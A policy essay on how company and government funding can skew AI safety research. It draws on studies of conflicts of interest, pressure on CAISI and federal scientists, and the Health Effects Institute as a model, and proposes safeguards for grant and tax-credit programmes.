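Suppose ten university groups look for deception in AI models with a long test that finds it in 30 percent of models, and ten others use a short test that finds it in 5 percent. If every group publishes one paper a year, the average rate across papers is 17.5 percent. A developer then funds only the groups using the short test, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. The average falls to about 11 percent, although nobody has misreported anything.

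Funding also affects which questions researchers ask. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. An AI developer could similarly fund studies of careless users rather than of its own design choices. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on the risks of interacting AI systems, and academics who rely on company grants may well neglect the topic too.

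Companies can attach conditions to the access they give researchers. For a set of experiments around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics whose leaders already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". The team published its plans in advance, but during the study Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the journals' reviewers didn't know about them. An AI developer could similarly strengthen a safeguard without telling the university that was testing it over the cloud.

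Statistical choices can also favour a company. In one internal study, Meta accepted a benefit to users' well-being as real if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10 percent of the time. In the election experiments, leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6 percent, a result that chance alone would produce 1.5 percent of the time. The researchers then corrected for having tested many outcomes, which is good practice. The correction raised the 1.5 percent to 7.6 percent, and they reported no significant effect, although the result would still have met the 10 percent threshold that Meta used for benefits.

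Delays can happen without bad intent. Researchers in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. A delay that long would outlast an AI Forge award.

Some researchers also hope to work for the companies they study. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites earlier work that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A doctoral student who could soon earn several times their stipend at a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, and a list of grants would not reveal that incentive.

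### How much company money there is

Gnewuch and Ruas examined the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10 percent listed company funding. The share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

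The 10 percent figure is a minimum, because authors forget to acknowledge funding and may not mention free computing or model access. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 27.65 percent had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third.

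The connections are closer in research on AI's social effects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that 58 percent of computer science professors working on AI ethics at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had received money from large technology companies. The sample was small and came only from elite universities, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

Disclosure reveals only some conflicts of interest. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records of jobs, grants and collaborations with Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They found that 49 percent of the papers had ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules, but only 20 percent revealed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no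 competing interests, 42 percent had at least one.

About a third of the papers with an academic editor were handled by an editor with a recent company connection, which was not disclosed in any of the published papers. The real numbers are probably higher, because public records showed only 14 percent of the years of company funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found using editors' CVs.

Company ties were most common in research on why people share false news and least common in research on how platforms work. This fits the idea that money draws researchers towards studying users, though the companies may simply have had more to offer researchers in the first area.

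None of these studies shows that company money changes the results of AI research, and the evidence for such an effect comes from other industries. Bosten and Kleinberg summarise a 2017 review which found that studies paid for by drug companies tended to favour the sponsor. In nutrition, studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. Some of the gap in medicine could be legitimate, because companies choose to test the drugs they expect to work. But drug trials have much stricter rules than AI evaluations, so there is little reason to expect a smaller problem in AI research.

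### Pressure from government

Public money would remove the commercial motive, but governments have interests too. In June 2026, the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control over testing. OpenAI and other companies argued for CAISI to keep its powers.

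CAISI still wasn't publishing five months later, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

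Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, added that treating model safety as a national security matter increases secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

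There is a good case for keeping some results secret, because a report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers. That doesn't justify withholding every assessment, since the centre could publish a model's score and keep the method private. The argument about prominence is also weak, because a centre can brief the White House without reporting to it, and an informal arrangement leaves no record of who asked for a finding to change.

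Federal health scientists have already faced something similar. In February 2025, NPR's *Unease grows at the CDC as Trump administration keeps grip on research* described a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention memo telling scientists to withdraw papers submitted to journals if the papers conflicted with an executive order on gender and the scientists couldn't adjust them. According to CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*, political appointees also held back three finished bird flu studies for weeks and ordered research on wildfires instead.

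Universities have come under pressure through their grants. FedScoop reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) appeared to have dropped many grants simply because the applications used phrases such as "environmental justice" or "equity". The EPA said it was cutting wasteful spending. The 19th's *This Researcher Studied How Climate Change Hurts Children. Trump Shut Her Down* describes a scientist who lost the final year of a grant to study how heat and air pollution affect children in New York. Thousands of other researchers across several agencies have had their work disrupted.

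The government has also attached demands to whole universities' funding, so professors can lose grants even when their work is excellent and uncontroversial. In April 2025 it froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected conditions on hiring, admissions and governance. A federal judge ruled that September that the freeze violated the First Amendment. Columbia agreed to pay $200 million over three years and accept an outside monitor to get its grants back.

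Advisory bodies are also vulnerable to their funders. According to NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026), the EPA ended a multi-year contract with the National Academies without a public explanation. Representative Kiley's plan to have an academy design a safe AI grant programme would carry the same risk.

In AI safety, research on discrimination or on how chatbots influence voters looks most exposed to pressure from funders. Researchers may respond by avoiding certain words in their applications, and later by avoiding the topics.

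### The Health Effects Institute

For more than 40 years, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) has taken money from both the EPA and the vehicle makers it regulates. In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The EPA and the companies distrusted each other and produced what *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) calls "dueling, defensive science". The two sides set up HEI in 1980 to resolve this. Greenbaum was HEI's president when the paper was published.

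The EPA normally pays half of HEI's core budget, and vehicle and engine makers pay the other half. The institute's list, *HEI Sponsors*, includes 24 of these companies. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the board of directors, but the board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the EPA or the companies. The Research Committee chooses studies by competition. A separate Review Committee examines the results, so the people who picked a study don't judge whether it succeeded.

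Sponsors can comment on HEI's five-year research plan, but they have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. HEI has full access to the underlying data and publishes every result, positive or negative, with a commentary from the Review Committee. It takes no policy positions, because the board worries that people would read later findings as support for an earlier stance.

HEI's rules prevent disputes like the one over a study by Tony Cox, who led the EPA's advisory committee on air pollution. E&E News' *Science adviser allowed oil group to edit research* reported that Cox had let the American Petroleum Institute edit the study before publication. Cox denied that the group had made meaningful changes, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether he was right.

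HEI's best-known test came from a Harvard study that followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. When the EPA used this study and a larger one from the American Cancer Society to justify new limits on fine particles in 1997, critics in industry and Congress demanded the data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard and the society asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis.

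The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the process. An expert panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found death rates 28 percent higher, compared with 26 percent in the original study. For the cancer society's study, it found 18 percent, compared with the original 17.

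The team then tested other explanations. Adding factors such as physical activity and marital status made little difference. Accounting for the fall in pollution during the Harvard study weakened the link substantially, as did including sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, in the larger study. The link with fine particles remained in both. A separate panel reviewed the work, and the original scientists published their comments in the same volume. The results included findings that each side might not have wanted, which is a fair sign that neither controlled them.

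The Health Effects Institute (HEI) still depends on its sponsors' continued funding. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for its main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Industry's share of those two sources rose from 55 to 70 percent. EPA's total funding rose because its contracts for HEI's energy research more than doubled, but a contract for a specified subject gives HEI less freedom than a general grant.

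### What would carry over to AI

| Feature of HEI | Fit with AI safety | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half public, half industry money | Poor, because few companies would pay | Fees that a law fixes for several years |
| Separate committees for choosing and reviewing | Good | Members from fields with fewer company ties, such as statistics |
| Publishing every result | Partial, since some findings would help attackers | Public summaries, with the dangerous details held back |
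| Full access to data | Poor, because developers control the models | Access agreements before the work starts |
| Five-year plan | Poor, because models change within months | Revision every six months, as in AI Forge |
| No policy positions | Good | None |

A research institute with few sponsors is more vulnerable to pressure from each of them. If HEI's 24 companies split half its budget equally, losing one would cut the budget by about 2 percent. If four AI developers split half the budget of a similar institute equally, losing one would cut it by an eighth. The staff could worry about that loss even if no developer threatened to leave.

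Secrecy is a harder problem. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, but an unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. Vehicle makers joined the Health Effects Institute (HEI) after Congress had ordered them to do the testing, so they would have had to do it even if they hadn't joined. AI developers don't yet have an equivalent reason to join a similar institute, though the FRONTIER Act's duties for the largest developers might give them one.

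Krewski's team also took about two years to finish its reanalysis. That was quick enough for a standard that lasts a decade but too slow for a dispute about an AI model that customers will stop using within a year. An AI institute would need a permanent reanalysis team, with contracts and secure computers ready before any dispute began.

### Safeguards for a grant or credit programme

Companies should be able to pay into a safety research fund and comment on its priorities, but outside scientists should choose the projects to guard against selective funding. The fund could also reserve a fifth of its money for topics that few companies study, such as how AI systems interact.

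To stop developers from using access as leverage, the university and the developer should sign an access agreement before the grant begins. The agreement would specify the model version and the length of access, and require the developer to log every change it makes to the model or its safeguards during the study. The developer could object to an experiment on security grounds, but the funder would decide. A developer that withdrew access because it disliked the findings would lose its safety tax credit for that year.

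To limit delays, the developer could have 30 days to ask the researchers to remove dangerous details, after which the researchers could publish. If the developer delivered the model three months late, the grant would run three months longer at the developer's expense.

The tax credit needs a different rule against selective publication, because the company runs the research itself. Publication conditions like ARI's only help if the government knows which studies to expect, so developers should register each project before the work starts. A developer that registered 40 projects of equal cost and published 25 would receive credit for 25. A company could still run private trials first and register only the experiments it likes, but auditors could look for such trials in its computing logs.

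Universities can't ban researchers from taking industry jobs without driving away many of the best ones. But they can require staff to report job negotiations with a company they are studying, and bring in a colleague without such ties to check the analysis. AI companies should report the money and free computing they give researchers, since researchers often fail to. American drug companies already have to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database. Editors and grant reviewers could check a similar database for AI research in minutes.

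Protecting research from the government mostly means limiting what officials can do after they award a grant. The agency should set aside the full amount at the start and cancel only for misconduct or missed goals. If it cancels, it should give written reasons and enough notice for students to be paid through the end of the academic year. Universities could still lose money in a wider political fight, so a safety laboratory is better off with several funders.

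Congress could also require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days. If the director found that publishing a summary would create a specific security danger, CAISI would instead send the full report to members of both parties on the relevant committees and tell the public that the report exists. A fixed term for the director would help less, because a president may still be able to fire them. A publication deadline is easier to enforce, since anyone can see when CAISI has missed it.
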